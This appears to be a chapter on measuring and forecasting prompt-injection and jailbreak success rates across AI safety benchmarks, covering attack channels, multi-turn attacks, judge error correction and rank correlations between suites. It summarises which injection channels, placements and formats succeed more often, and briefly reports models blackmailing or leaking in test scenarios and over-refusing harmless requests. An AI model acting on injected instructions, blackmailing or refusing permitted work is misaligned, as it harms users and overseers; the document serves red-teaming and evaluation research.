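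Changing the mix of tasks can change which model has the lower attack-success rate. In a prize contest that Anthropic held with Gray Swan, outside experts attacked several models, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 tied at 0.19% of attempts succeeding. On coding tasks the rates were 0.1% for Sonnet 5 and 0.41% for Opus 4.8, and on tool use they were 0.35% and zero. With successes this rare, some of the difference may be chance. If it is real, a suite of coding tasks would favour Sonnet 5 and a suite of tool-use tasks would favour Opus 4.8, and no number of further attempts on the original mix would have separated them.

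For Saban's 140 failed browser attacks, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 2.1% on the success rate. The results give no reason to doubt that bound for those browser tasks, but it did not indicate that rates on the related coding suite would be far higher.

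## How far does the rate move when one feature of the test changes?

Saban's browser and coding suites differ in their tasks, their attacks and how the attacker's text reaches the model, so his results can't show which difference raised the rate. Researchers can isolate the effect of one feature with a controlled comparison, in which they change that feature, keep most of the test the same and measure how far the attack-success rate moves. If the change moves every model's rate by a similar amount, a forecaster can measure the shift on old models and apply it to a new one. Otherwise, the forecaster needs data on the new model.

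### Where the attacker's text appears

An agent reads a tool's description before using the tool and the tool's output afterwards. An attacker who controls the tool can put instructions in either one.

In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) measured how much it matters whether an attacker's text is in a tool's output or its description. They ran 13 models on AgentDojo's four suites (banking, Slack, travel and workspace). The attacker controlled one of each agent's tools and put identical text in one place or the other. The user's task, the attacker's goal, the other tools and the scoring code stayed the same.

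On average, attacks succeeded 37.5% of the time through the output and 31.5% through the description. These averages are close because changing the channel produced large shifts in opposite directions, which partly cancel out.

| Model | Tool output | Tool description |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.4% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |

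The 13 models form 78 pairs. In 35 of those pairs (44.9%), the model with the lower attack-success rate on tool outputs had the higher rate on descriptions. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about 39 pairs, so the tool-output results were barely better than chance at predicting which of two models would do better on descriptions. Many of the reversals involve Gemini-3-Flash or GPT-5.4, but 19 of the 55 pairs without either model also reverse.

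The GPT-5.4 result matters most for interpreting a low score. All 403 attacks through tool output failed, so by the rule of three the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 0.7%. The same text succeeded 18% to 41% of the time, depending on the suite, when it came through the description.

Sakib and colleagues also calculated how far a test of tool output alone underestimates each model's risk, by comparing its rate with the rate on whichever channel was worse in each suite. The mean shortfall was 9.1 percentage points, but the median was only 1.4. Five models had no shortfall, while Gemini-3-Flash (65.8 points) and GPT-5.4 (29.4 points) accounted for about four-fifths of the total. Those two were also the only models with a rate below 10% on tool output, so the median greatly understates the shortfall for the only models that looked safe. Two models are too few to show that a low rate on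 tool output usually comes with a much higher rate on another channel, and a model with a low rate has more room to rise.

#### Predicting the weaker channel

A model's weaker channel is the one through which attacks succeed more often. To test whether it stays the same on new tasks, Sakib and colleagues took the channel that was weaker on average across three suites and predicted that it would also be weaker on the fourth. They did this for every model, leaving out each suite in turn, and 40 of the 52 predictions (76.9%) were correct.

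The method was right 40 times out of 52 (76.9%). Always guessing tool output, which was the weaker channel more often, would have been right 34 times (65.4%), counting the three ties as tool output. All of the method's advantage comes from GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash, where it was right all eight times and the simple guess was always wrong. On the other 11 models it was right 32 times out of 44, two fewer than the simple guess. It was wrong all four times for Qwen3-32B, whose weaker channel changes from suite to suite. The 95% interval for the method's accuracy, 59.6% to 92.3%, includes the accuracy of the simple guess.

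The method is still useful because the two models it got right are the ones for which testing the wrong channel would have been most misleading. Only strong preferences for one channel seem to carry over between AgentDojo suites.

Whether a model is more vulnerable to attacks through descriptions or through outputs may change from one benchmark to another. Sakib and colleagues repeated the comparison outside AgentDojo, with four models and four simple scenarios. Gemini-3-Flash was again more vulnerable through descriptions (100% against 0%) and GPT-4.1 through outputs (100% against 50%). Llama-3.3-70B switched from being more vulnerable through outputs on AgentDojo (32.3% against 4.8%) to being more vulnerable through descriptions in the small test (75% against 25%). With only four scenarios, the switch could be due to the particular tasks, but a forecaster moving between benchmarks also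 faces a change of tasks. The main experiment also used a single template for the attacker's text, so it can't show whether the pattern would hold with a different one.

A defence's effect can also depend on the channel. On the banking suite, with three models, repeating the user's request to the agent lowered the success rate of attacks through tool output from 18.1% to 10.4%. The rate for attacks through the description was 51.1% without this defence and 54.6% with it. A filter that withheld some tools from the agent brought both rates to zero, but the share of ordinary user tasks completed fell from 64.6% to 27.1%.

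### One message or a whole conversation

In a single-turn attack, the attacker sends one message and the tester scores the answer. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker continues the conversation. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study for Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security products, compares the two on 15 commercial models. Each model received 2,006 single-turn prompts and, on average, 466 multi-turn attacks.

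| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

The attack-success rate rose from single-turn to multi-turn tests for all five Claude models but fell by at least 26 points for all three Amazon models. Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off had almost the same single-turn rate, but Nova had the lowest multi-turn rate of the 15 models and Grok had the highest. A formula that uses only the single-turn rate could not have predicted both results.

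The differences in the table can't be attributed to conversation length alone, because other features of the test changed too. Conley and Chang do not state that the two halves of the study used the same harmful goals, and their categories suggest they did not. The single-turn categories include hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, while the multi-turn categories include murder, forest exploitation and attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. Conley and Chang also chose prompts partly for their high success rates. If the single-turn set contained a lot of material that Amazon's models readily produce, Amazon's rates would fall in the multi-turn half even if conversation length had no effect. Apart from having more turns, the multi-turn attacker could also revise its approach after each answer.

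The denominators also differ. The 6,986 multi-turn attacks came from 1,456 conversations, an average of about 4.8 per conversation, and the multi-turn ASR is the share of attacks that succeeded, not the share of conversations. The margins of error are calculated as if every attack were independent. The margin for Claude Opus 4.5 is about ±3 points on that basis, but it could be as wide as ±6 if attacks in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together. Both margins are much too small to explain shifts of 25 points or more.

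Cisco sells products for testing and protecting AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that published single-turn scores are not enough. It also describes collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the developers whose models it ranked. None of this makes the rates wrong, but Conley and Chang reused Cisco's existing verdicts on each attack without rechecking them, so an outside replication with matched goals would be very useful.

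In a much cleaner comparison from the study, Cisco tested Grok 4.1 Fast with and without reasoning before answering, and changed nothing else. Reasoning lowered the attack-success rate by 10 points in single-turn tests and by 45 points in multi-turn tests. A forecaster who measured the benefit of reasoning only on single-turn attacks would have greatly underestimated it for multi-turn ones.

#### Studies with matched goals

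*MT-JailBench* (2026) notes that little systematic work compares multi-turn attacks while holding other conditions fixed. The studies that come closest find a smaller effect than Cisco did.

*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) presents the same attacks either as one prompt or spread over several turns. On average, the single prompts succeeded 21.0% of the time and the conversations 24.1%, but the more effective format varied by model. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only as conversations and 8.3% only as single prompts. For GPT-3.5, a third worked only as single prompts and none only as conversations. These are old models, but the design separates the effect of the number of turns from that of the attacker's ability to adapt, and adding turns alone didn't consistently raise or lower success rates.

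*MultiBreak* (2026) compares single-turn prompts and conversations that pursue the same harmful goals, but the attacks are not matched because a separate program wrote the single-turn prompts. Conversations succeeded more often overall, and in one category the gain from using six turns reached 44.8%. That figure comes from the five categories with the lowest single-turn rates. Selecting them this way exaggerates the effect, because some categories score low partly by chance and would tend to score higher in any second test.

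An average increase can also come from a single type of attack. *APort Vault* (2026) tests whether agents make payments that they should not. In one category of attack, 112 of 2,183 multi-turn attempts succeeded, compared with 1 of 2,184 single-turn attempts. In the other five categories combined, 18 multi-turn and 9 single-turn attempts succeeded, out of more than 30,000 of each. A forecaster who applied the increase across all six categories to a suite without that category would predict a rise that probably wouldn't occur.

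In Cisco's earlier study of eight open-weight models, multi-turn attack-success rates were two to ten times the single-turn rates, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*. An increase is therefore the sensible default assumption for a new model, but a range from twofold to tenfold is too wide to give a useful estimate of the rate, and given the Amazon results, a decrease is also possible.

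### Who decides what counts as a success

A tester can change the judge without running the model again. Nguyen and colleagues scored eight families of jailbreaks on three small open models with three judges: a classifier trained on human preferences, the grading model, and the keyword judge, which looks only for refusal phrases. Here are the rates for three of the families.

| Attack family | Keyword judge | Classifier | Graded by a model |
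|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation had the highest rate of all eight families under the first two judges and the lowest under the third. The classifier gave translation a much higher rate than the grading model did but gave the fictional scenarios a lower one, so the judges cannot be ordered from lenient to strict.

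Changing the judge changed the ranking of attacks but not the ranking of models, though only three models were tested. Averaged over the eight attacks, Llama 2 had the lowest rate under every judge and Vicuna the highest, with Qwen3 in between. The rates themselves changed a lot. Llama 2's was 45% with the keyword judge and 10% with the grading model.

The gap between 96.0% and 2.7% reflects both the choice of judge and the way answers were selected. When an attack produced several answers, the keyword judge counted a success if any of them passed, while the classifier scored only one, chosen by a separate program. Nobody has checked the grading model's accuracy on this task. The closest evidence comes from another experiment, in which Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of 50 harmful requests 100 times without a jailbreak. The three judges found at least one success for 100%, 80% and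 50% of the requests, and one person's informal reading found about 42%. This supports the grading model over the keyword judge, but only weakly, because it relies on a single informal reading.

#### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If testers know how often a judge errs, they can correct the observed rate. Let $t$ be the true-positive rate, the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes. Let $f$ be the false-positive rate, the share of real failures that it also counts as successes. If the true ASR is $\theta$, the judge will report

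$$p = t\theta + f(1-\theta)$$

and solving for the true rate gives

$$\theta = \frac{p-f}{t-f}$$

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models used as judges. Testers estimate $t$ and $f$ from a calibration set, a sample of answers with known labels.

When the true attack-success rate is near zero, most of the successes a judge reports are false positives. If a judge catches 90% of real successes and wrongly counts 2% of failures as successes, then in 1,000 attempts with 10 real successes it would report about 29 on average, and about 20 of those would be false.

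| True ASR | Real successes counted | Failures counted by mistake | Observed ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 20 | 2.0% |
| 0.5% | 4.5 | 19.9 | 2.4% |
| 2% | 18 | 19.6 | 3.8% |
| 20% | 180 | 16 | 19.6% |

When the true attack-success rate is 20%, about one in 12 recorded successes is a mistake, and the observed rate is nearly right. When the true rate is 0.5%, four in five recorded successes are mistakes, and the observed rate is about five times the true rate. A model with a true rate of 0.5% therefore has almost the same observed rate as a model on which no attack works.

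The same thing happens with a real judge outside AI safety. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a language model judged whether two comments on a scientific paper made the same criticism, with a true-positive rate of 87.1% and a false-positive rate of 3.2%. Correcting for these errors lowers an observed rate of 5% to 2.1% but leaves an observed rate of 20% at 20%.

The correction is least precise where it matters most. Suppose the tester in the example above estimated $f$ from 200 known failures, four of which the judge counted as successes. The Wilson interval for $f$ runs from 0.8% to 5.0%, so an observed ASR of 2.4% could correspond to a true rate anywhere from zero to about 1.9%, before allowing for sampling error in the ASR. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the estimate also becomes unstable when $t$ and $f$ are close,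 because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

Judges can also miss real successes, which raises the upper bound that a tester can infer from a result of zero. If a judge makes no false positives but catches only a fifth of real successes, zero recorded successes in 1,000 attempts gives an upper bound of $3/(1{,}000 \times 0.2)$, or 1.5%, instead of the usual 0.3%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that caught roughly that share of failure patterns in a live transaction system. It argues that a reported rate of zero cannot bound the true rate at all without independent human labels. The 1.5% bound is consistent with this, because a tester needs such labels to know that the judge catches a fifth of real successes.

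Repeated attempts can badly inflate the measured success rate even when the judge rarely errs on single answers, because one false positive is enough to count a goal as a success. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a judge that marks 1% of failed answers as successes. If its errors are independent and the attacker gets 50 tries at each goal ($k = 50$), it will count 39.5% of goals as successes even if no attack works.

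A forecast from one suite to another depends on whether the judge errs equally often on both. Reusing one calibration set for several models assumes that the judge errs equally often on all of them, and reusing it across tasks or attacks requires a similar assumption. This assumption is false for the keyword judge, which errs far more often on translation attacks than on attacks whose failures end in a plain refusal. If a judge's false-positive rate is 1% on the source suite and 6% on the target, the observed ASR of a model that resists every attack will rise sixfold. Before attributing such a rise to a change in the model, a forecaster should have people label some answers from the target suite as well.

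Testers can also rely less on the judge. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an authorised task, first uses mechanical checks to find definite violations and sends only the remaining runs to a language model. Because that model flags too many runs, *ScopeBench* applies the correction to the results for the runs it judged. The paper treats the corrected figure as a secondary analysis, which seems wise because the figure can depend heavily on a small calibration set.

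### Which shifts are regular

Shifts in the attack-success rate $p$ are convenient to compare on the logit scale, $\log(p/(1-p))$, which stretches out rates near 0% and 100%. If a change in the test moved every model by the same distance on this scale, the models' ranking would stay the same, and a forecaster could estimate the shift from any group of models.

Moving the attacker's text from a tool's output to its description shifts Gemini-3-Flash up by 3.4 and GPT-4.1 down by 2.8. Sakib and colleagues fitted two statistical models to all 6,830 attempts, one in which the channel carrying the text has the same effect on every AI model and one in which its effect can differ. Allowing separate effects improved the fit by 1,036, compared with about 12 expected from chance alone. The attempts share tasks and are not fully independent, which inflates that number, but hardly enough to make a shared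 effect plausible. The attacker's particular goal mattered even more than the channel, and its effect also varied between AI models.

Other changes of channel have more consistent effects. *ASPI* (2026), a benchmark in which agents sometimes have to ask the user for clarification, compares instructions that arrive through tools with those that appear to come from the user. On nearly all models, attacks through the user's channel succeeded much more often. For the most advanced models, the rate rose from near zero to more than 60%. This makes sense, since developers train models to do what users ask. *LivePI* (2026) also finds that the same malicious goal succeeds far more often through channels that a system treats as a source of instructions. A forecaster can be fairly confident about the direction of this shift, but its size varies. When ASPI's attacks arrived in response to a request for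 clarification, Claude Opus 4.7 became less robust, and attack-success rates rose sharply for Gemini, Qwen and Kimi models.

Some changes to a test shift the rate predictably because of how the test works. For a fixed set of attacks, allowing more attempts can't lower the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeds at least once. Placing the attacker's text later in a task lowers the rate, mostly because many agents finish before they reach it. In the 20 scenarios of *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), the odds of success fell to about a third of their previous value with each step from the first position to the third. A suite with longer tasks could undo that drop even with the same model.

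The format of a web page has a similar effect. Over 5,200 runs, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) finds that injected instructions work more often when the model receives the page as plain text than as raw code, and that format matters more than the model's size. But many of the low rates on raw code came from models that failed to produce a usable answer. A more capable model might read the code correctly and follow the injected instructions, so this pattern may not last.

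When a shift depends on the model, using results from other developers' models to predict it can be worse than not using them. When Sakib and colleagues used such results to choose which channel to attack, the average ASR was 30.5%, compared with 37.5% for always attacking through tool output. (A higher rate is better here because the aim is to find the weakness.) Testing the model itself worked much better. With only five pairs of tasks from the new suite, each run through both channels, they reached 44.1%, which matched the 44.0% they got from three full suites of earlier results. A perfect choice every time would have reached 46.5%.

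## Do models keep their ranking from one safety benchmark to another?

A forecaster who can't predict a model's attack-success rate on a new benchmark may still predict how the model ranks against others. That is often enough for a company choosing among ten models. Two published benchmarks usually differ in their tasks, attacks, judge and format, so the only way to find out whether models keep their ranking is to run the same set of models, called a panel, on both.

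### How to measure agreement between rankings

A rank correlation measures, from −1 to +1, how closely two benchmarks agree on the order of the same models. Here are the ranks of five invented models on three benchmarks, where rank 1 is the lowest attack-success rate.

| Model | Suite 1 | Suite 2 | Suite 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Beech | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Cedar | 3 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
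| Elm | 4 | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| Oak | 5 | 4 | 2 | 11 |

Spearman's correlation uses the difference $d$ between a model's two ranks. For $n$ models without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Between suites 1 and 2, four models move by one place and Cedar stays put, so $\sum d^2 = 4$ and $\rho = 0.8$.

Kendall's tau compares how two suites order each pair of models. If $C$ pairs keep their order and $D$ pairs swap, then $\tau = (C-D)/(C+D)$. Of the ten pairs here, only Ash–Beech and Elm–Oak swap, so $\tau = (8-2)/10 = 0.6$. A variant, $\tau_b$, adjusts for ties. Without ties, the share of pairs that keep their order is $(1+\tau)/2$, or 80% here. The 35 swaps in 78 pairs that Sakib and colleagues found between tool outputs and descriptions give a tau of about 0.10.

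Kendall's W summarises three or more rankings at once. Add up each model's ranks and let $S$ be the sum of squared differences between those totals and their mean. For $m$ rankings of $n$ models,

$$W = \frac{12S}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

The totals in the table have a mean of 9, so $S = 46$ and $W = 0.51$. W is 1 when all the rankings are identical and averages $1/m$ when they are unrelated, which is 0.33 for three suites. The 0.51 comes almost entirely from agreement between suites 1 and 2, since suite 3 has a Spearman correlation of −0.2 with the first and 0.2 with the second.

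### Benchmarks with the same label

The largest study of such correlations, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), covers chatbots rather than agents. It ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 for safety and 17 for capability. The researchers labelled each benchmark with the concept it was meant to measure, such as refusal, bias or reasoning, and computed Spearman's correlation for every pair. They excluded four benchmarks because the best models scored barely higher than the median model, and four more because the results depended too much on how a model formatted its answer, which left 48.

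Capability benchmarks with the same label ranked the models consistently, but safety benchmarks often did not. Within the refusal, safety detection and bias groups, correlations between benchmarks varied widely, and many were close to zero or negative. The refusal group includes HarmBench and several other tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, so a good rank on one refusal benchmark does not reliably predict a model's rank on another.

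"Refusal" may cover several behaviours that a model can have to different degrees, so two sound benchmarks could measure different ones. Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. Reasoning benchmarks correlated with knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as with one another, which suggests that a general ability drives both. The agreement among capability benchmarks therefore does not show that their labels are precise. Some safety scores also track general capability.

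One correlation between safety labels was strong but negative. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, which other benchmarks measure as over-refusal. This correlation is still useful for forecasting, because a model with an unusually low attack-success rate on a refusal benchmark will probably rank badly on over-refusal.

The findings were similar for models released before and after October 2024, so they do not seem specific to one generation of models. But every benchmark in the study uses single question-and-answer exchanges, and none tests an agent that acts over several steps.

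#### Format against subject

Desai and colleagues also tested whether benchmarks correlate because they share a subject or a scoring format. For the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, they used a regression to predict each pair's correlation from whether the two shared a subject label and whether they shared a format (multiple choice, free text matched to a fixed answer, or free text graded by a language model). The coefficient for a shared format was 0.275, about twice the 0.138 for a shared label.

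Reducing the formats to two, graded by a language model or not, raised the coefficient for format to 0.526 and lowered the one for the label to −0.058. These coefficients are hard to interpret because format and label divide the benchmarks in almost the same way. All but one of the refusal benchmarks use a language model as judge, and none of the reasoning and comprehension benchmarks do, so the regression has very little data to separate the two effects. The one exception, a multiple-choice refusal test, suggests that format matters more, since it ranked the models more like other multiple-choice tests than like the other refusal tests.

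The bias benchmarks offer a cleaner comparison, because several of them measure both race and gender bias. Models' rankings on a benchmark's gender scores were closer to their rankings on its race scores than to their rankings on another benchmark's gender scores. This suggests that the subject affects rankings less than the choice of benchmark does.

Format can even change the ranking on a single benchmark. An earlier study, HELM, had run three of the same models on 14 of the same benchmarks, but it had shown the models examples of correctly formatted answers. On four benchmarks that match free text to a fixed answer, Desai and colleagues got a different order, and these are the four they excluded for formatting. One of them, bAbI, told models to reply with a single word, although 52 of its 1,000 questions had two-word answers. On those 52 questions, 47 models scored zero. (Three models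 are too few to say much about rankings in general, but the cause is clear enough in this case.)

A shared judge and answer format are therefore at least as good a reason to expect similar rankings as a shared label. But two benchmarks that use the same judge also share its mistakes, so their agreement can be misleading. If the judge misclassifies a model's style of refusal, that model would rank badly on both.

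### Correlations in small panels

Running agents is slow and expensive, so studies of agent benchmarks use far fewer models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on AgentHarm, InjecAgent, AgentDojo and R-Judge. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe.

Across 18 models, doing less harm on AgentHarm had almost no correlation with recognising harmless records on R-Judge (Spearman +0.02). The first seven models had seemed to show a trade-off, in which those that did least harm on AgentHarm tended to be the worst at recognising harmless records (−0.64).

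Chance alone could explain the first result. If two rankings are unrelated, Spearman's correlation still varies around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$. The table gives the approximate range that contains 95% of these correlations.

| Models in the panel | Range of chance correlations |
|---|---|
| 7 | −0.80 to +0.80 |
| 12 | −0.59 to +0.59 |
| 18 | −0.48 to +0.48 |
| 53 | −0.27 to +0.27 |
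| 100 | −0.20 to +0.20 |

Two unrelated rankings of seven models have a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, about a quarter of the time. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from their 18 models, about a quarter of the sets also had correlations that strong.

Other correlations in the study also shrank as the panel grew. The knowledge score below combines MMLU and GPQA, two tests of factual and scientific knowledge. The misconduct test puts models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information.

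| Scores compared | Smaller panel | Larger panel |
|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm safety and recognising harmless records | −0.64 (7 models) | +0.02 (18) |
| MMLU and recognising harmless records | +0.85 (9) | +0.16 (20) |
| Knowledge score and avoiding misconduct | −0.44 (21) | −0.16 (40) |

The last change could be due to chance, since its 95% interval includes zero. But early correlations tend to shrink, because researchers pursue the ones that look large, and chance is more likely to have exaggerated those.

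The sample is also small. It has only 18 models, and models from the same developer often share data and training methods, so they provide less information than 18 unrelated models would. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the +0.02 correlation after removing each of the eight developers in turn, it ranged from −0.22 to +0.39. The data do not support a trade-off, but they can't exclude a moderate correlation in either direction.

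The individual rankings show that one score can't simply replace another. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models, but it was the worst at recognising harmless cases on R-Judge and had the second-worst resistance on InjecAgent. Its AgentHarm score may partly reflect incompetence, since AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Across all 18 models, the published AgentHarm and InjecAgent scores have a Spearman correlation of about −0.24, which could easily be due to chance.

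Rankings can also depend on how a benchmark summarises its results. R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model identifies with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, so F1 would rank them below that program even though all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

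### A pair of tests that agrees

Wang and colleagues did find agreement between one pair of tests, AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test. For the jailbreak test, they put 50 forbidden requests into three published jailbreak templates and graded the answers with StrongREJECT's method. Across 19 models, the correlation between the two tests was +0.72 after they adjusted for the knowledge score, with a 95% interval of +0.17 to +0.97 when they resampled the developers.

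In both tests, a user asks for something harmful, and the score rises the more the model helps. In AgentHarm the model is an agent with tools and a task of several steps, while in the jailbreak test it is a chatbot that only writes text. The agreement between the two is therefore evidence that a tendency to comply with harmful requests carries over from conversation to action.

The correlation between scores on two tests depends on how much the tests measure the same thing. Suppose that willingness to help with harmful requests explains a share $a$ of the variance in models' scores on one test and a share $b$ on the other, and that the remaining variance is unrelated. The correlation between the two scores is then $\sqrt{ab}$. If both shares are 70%, the correlation is 0.7. If $a$ stays at 70% but $b$ is only 10%, it drops to 0.26.

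The other results from the study fit this account. After the same adjustment, the jailbreak scores had a correlation of +0.21 with InjecAgent, where the harmful instruction comes from a third party, and −0.11 with the ability to recognise harmless records. AgentHarm's correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks was only +0.13, and nobody in those scenarios asks the model to do harm. (With about 20 models, none of these three differs clearly from zero.)

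If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.72 means that in about 76% of pairs of models, the model that is safer on one test will also be safer on the other. That share would be 56% at the low end of the interval and 93% at the high end. A buyer would do better using such a forecast than guessing, but how much better is uncertain.

Missing results add to the uncertainty, because two models had jailbreak scores but couldn't complete AgentHarm's tool-using tasks. Wang and colleagues tried every possible pair of scores for them, and the correlation stayed between +0.46 and +0.78. But if both models had been very safe, with scores of 0.90, the interval would have run from −0.22 to +0.90. Both tests also use OpenAI models as graders, which could itself make the rankings agree. Replacing AgentHarm's score with a refusal rate judged by a Gemini model lowered the correlation only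 to +0.67, so shared graders probably don't explain much of the correlation.

### Twelve models on four agent benchmarks

Li and colleagues report much less agreement. They ran 12 recent models on AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench. ODCV-Bench has no attacker and tests whether an agent breaks rules under pressure to meet a performance target. For the 11 models with results on all four benchmarks, they report a W of 0.10 (p = 0.94) and conclude that the rankings are no more alike than random ones.

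A W of 0.10 is lower than the 0.25 that random rankings would give on average for four benchmarks, and it corresponds to an average Spearman correlation of about −0.2. Chance could produce a value this low, but so could a column with its scale reversed, and some values in the AgentDojo column are surprising. Here are the results for seven of the twelve models, where higher numbers mean less safe.

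| Model | AgentHarm | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench | AgentDojo as printed | AgentDojo if reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 0% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 0% | 12% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 0% | 45% | 100% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20% | 0% | 30% | 97% | 3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4% | 0% | 36% | 50% | 50% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 2% | 67% | 40% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | missing | 42% | 16% | 92% | 8% |

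According to the printed results, three leading models obeyed every injected instruction on AgentDojo and none on InjecAgent, which also tests prompt injection. Li and colleagues attribute the first result to highly capable agents following all instructions, including injected ones.

#### Is the AgentDojo column reversed?

Li and colleagues calculated AgentDojo's attack-success rate as one minus a value called "security". Debenedetti and colleagues, describing AgentDojo's original design, write that a "security function" checks whether the attacker's goal has been met. Invariant Labs, which helped develop AgentDojo, describes security in the same way. By that definition, a value of 1 marks a successful attack, so the formula Li and colleagues used gives the share of attacks that failed.

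But Li and colleagues probably ran a later version of the benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues, written for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, Inspect. Their setup included a suite called Workspace Plus and an option to leave out sandbox tasks, and the Inspect version has both. The guide to that version defines security as whether the agent *avoided* the attacker's goal, but then labels the same measure "targeted attack success rate". The printed column is correct if the definition is right and reversed if the label is right.

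Other measurements suggest that the figures are reversed. On AgentDojo's four original suites, Sakib and colleagues found that all 403 attacks on GPT-5.4 through tool output failed, which matches the reversed figure of 0% and is very hard to reconcile with 100%. The Inspect guide also lists attack-success rates of 8.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 31.4% for GPT-4o, both much older models. It is possible that the rate rose to 100% for their successors, but that would be remarkable.

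Some evidence counts against reversing the column. Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models were often easier to attack, because weaker ones failed to carry out the attacker's task even when the injection had redirected them. That supports the explanation from Li and colleagues. Reversing the column would also give Llama 4 Maverick an attack-success rate of only 8% on AgentDojo, although it had by far the highest rate on InjecAgent. AgentDojo's tasks are longer, so the gap could arise because Maverick was unable to complete the attacker's tasks, but it still makes the reversed reading less plausible.

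Overall, the column is probably reversed, but the documentation doesn't confirm it. The scoring code or the original logs would settle the question.

Reversing the column makes a large difference to the conclusion. With the column as printed, recalculating W from the published table's rounded rates and correcting for ties gives 0.19. Rounding and the treatment of ties may explain the difference from 0.10. With the column reversed, W is 0.56, and the usual approximate test gives a p-value of about 0.01. The strongest correlation between any two of the benchmarks, a tau of −0.53 between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, would become +0.53.

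Even a W of 0.56 would be weak evidence that the benchmarks agree about most models. If the column really is reversed, Grok 4.20 is the least safe of the 11 models on all four benchmarks, and much of the agreement comes from that. The other ten models all score zero on InjecAgent, so it can't rank them. On the remaining three benchmarks, W for those ten is 0.48, compared with 0.33 for random rankings. Random rankings of ten models would show that much agreement about one time in six.

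This study can't support the claim that agent-safety rankings are unrelated until someone checks the data. The panel from Wang and colleagues doesn't depend on the disputed column. Its rankings on AgentHarm and InjecAgent, which both studies used, also differed, but the panel is too small to measure by how much.

### When nearly every model scores zero

The InjecAgent column has a different problem, however one reads the documentation. Ten of the twelve models scored 0%. This is a floor effect, in which nearly every model scores so close to zero that the test can't reliably rank them.

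Each model was tested on 50 cases, so a score of zero has a 95% Wilson interval of 0% to about 7%. A model with a true attack-success rate of 2% would score zero 36% of the time. Some of the ten models could easily be many times more vulnerable than others.

The twelve models form 66 pairs, 45 of which are tied on InjecAgent. Another ten differ only because a single attack succeeded against Grok 4.20. Only the 11 pairs that include Llama 4 Maverick, which has a rate of 42%, show a clear difference. Any correlation between InjecAgent and another benchmark therefore depends mostly on one or two models. Because InjecAgent measured hardly any differences in resistance, its tau of 0.03 with ODCV-Bench is not evidence that resistance to injection is unrelated to rule-breaking.

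Li and colleagues had already tried to avoid this by using the version of InjecAgent with the reinforcing line of text, because the standard version gave most models an attack-success rate close to zero.

Whether scores bunch near zero, a floor effect, depends on both the benchmark and the models tested. In the study by Wang and colleagues, InjecAgent's attack-success rates on 18 somewhat older models ranged from 6% to 69%, counting only valid outputs. That spread was wide enough to rank those models, but the benchmark can hardly rank the next generation. A correlation measured when scores were spread out may not help to order newer models that all score near zero.

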